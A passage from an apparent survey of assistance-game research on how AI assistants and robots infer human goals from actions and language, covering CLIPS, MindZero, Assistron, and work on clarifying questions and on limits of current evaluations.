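An assistant partly creates the situation it observes. Goldman and colleagues noted this about an assistant that opens a panel, and the problem is worse for CLIPS because its joint plans also predict what the assistant will do. Suppose the joint plan for goal A has the assistant fetch a key, so it should move at each step with probability 0.9. For goal B, the principal needs no help, so the assistant should stay still with probability 0.9. If the assistant waits three steps for instructions and counts its own stillness as evidence, the odds favour B by 729 to 1, even though it stood still because it hadn't yet decided what to do. CLIPS therefore infers the principal's goal only from her behaviour, and uses its own actions to work out the state of the world.

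What an assistant can infer from the principal's actions also changes once she expects help. Suppose Alice wants either plates alone or both plates and forks. If she were working alone and wanted both, each trip would be equally likely to be for either. Three trips for plates would then be eight times as likely if she wanted plates alone as if she wanted both. But if she has seen the assistant fetching forks, she will leave the forks to it, and her three trips are no evidence about whether she wants them. An assistant that ignored this would conclude that she doesn't want forks and stop bringing them. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what a robot can infer from one action depends on the person's whole strategy, because the strategy determines how likely that action was.

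Laidlaw and colleagues' recordings show a small effect of this kind. They trained one imitation model on people building alone and another on people building with a human assistant. Each model was slightly better than the other at predicting people in the situation it was trained on, with errors of 2.11 against 2.13 for people alone and 2.06 against 2.15 for people with help. A model trained on both did better than either, probably because it had twice as much data.

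Helping with the wrong goal also wastes effort. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper in a grid world has to guess which two coloured blocks someone wants to put together. If it waits too long, there is little left to do, and if it commits too early, it may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course. A robot can also act to get better evidence. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers its partner towards choices that reveal their intended recipe. The researchers tested it in a cooking simulation with 30 recipes.

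### Assistants outside games

Some researchers have begun to test assistants of this kind on other tasks. In *Assistron* (2026), a robot uses speech and joystick input to infer the movement its user intends. People had to rearrange real objects to match a picture the robot couldn't see, using their own words to instruct it. They spent about half as much time actively controlling the robot as they did with the joystick alone, and those who were worst with the joystick gained the most. The robot sometimes misunderstood what they wanted, and they had to override it.

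Other work infers goals without a predefined list of candidates. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines what people say they prefer with what they do, and *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter to infer the goals of someone who shares control of a robot.

Assistance games also apply to conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats the user's intention as the unknown part of the reward and has the assistant work out whether a question is worth asking. In the tests, the assistant's model of the user deliberately differed from the simulated user, since no assistant will have a perfect model of a real user.

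*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes some details from image descriptions and rewards an assistant for recovering them by asking simulated users, who can run out of patience. It then tests the assistant with real users.

No reported trial has tested any of these assistants in daily use. In the studies of Assistron and AssistanceZero, the researchers assigned participants a goal so that they could check whether the assistant had helped with the right one. At home or at work, there is no assigned goal to check against, and people may not know exactly what they want when they start.
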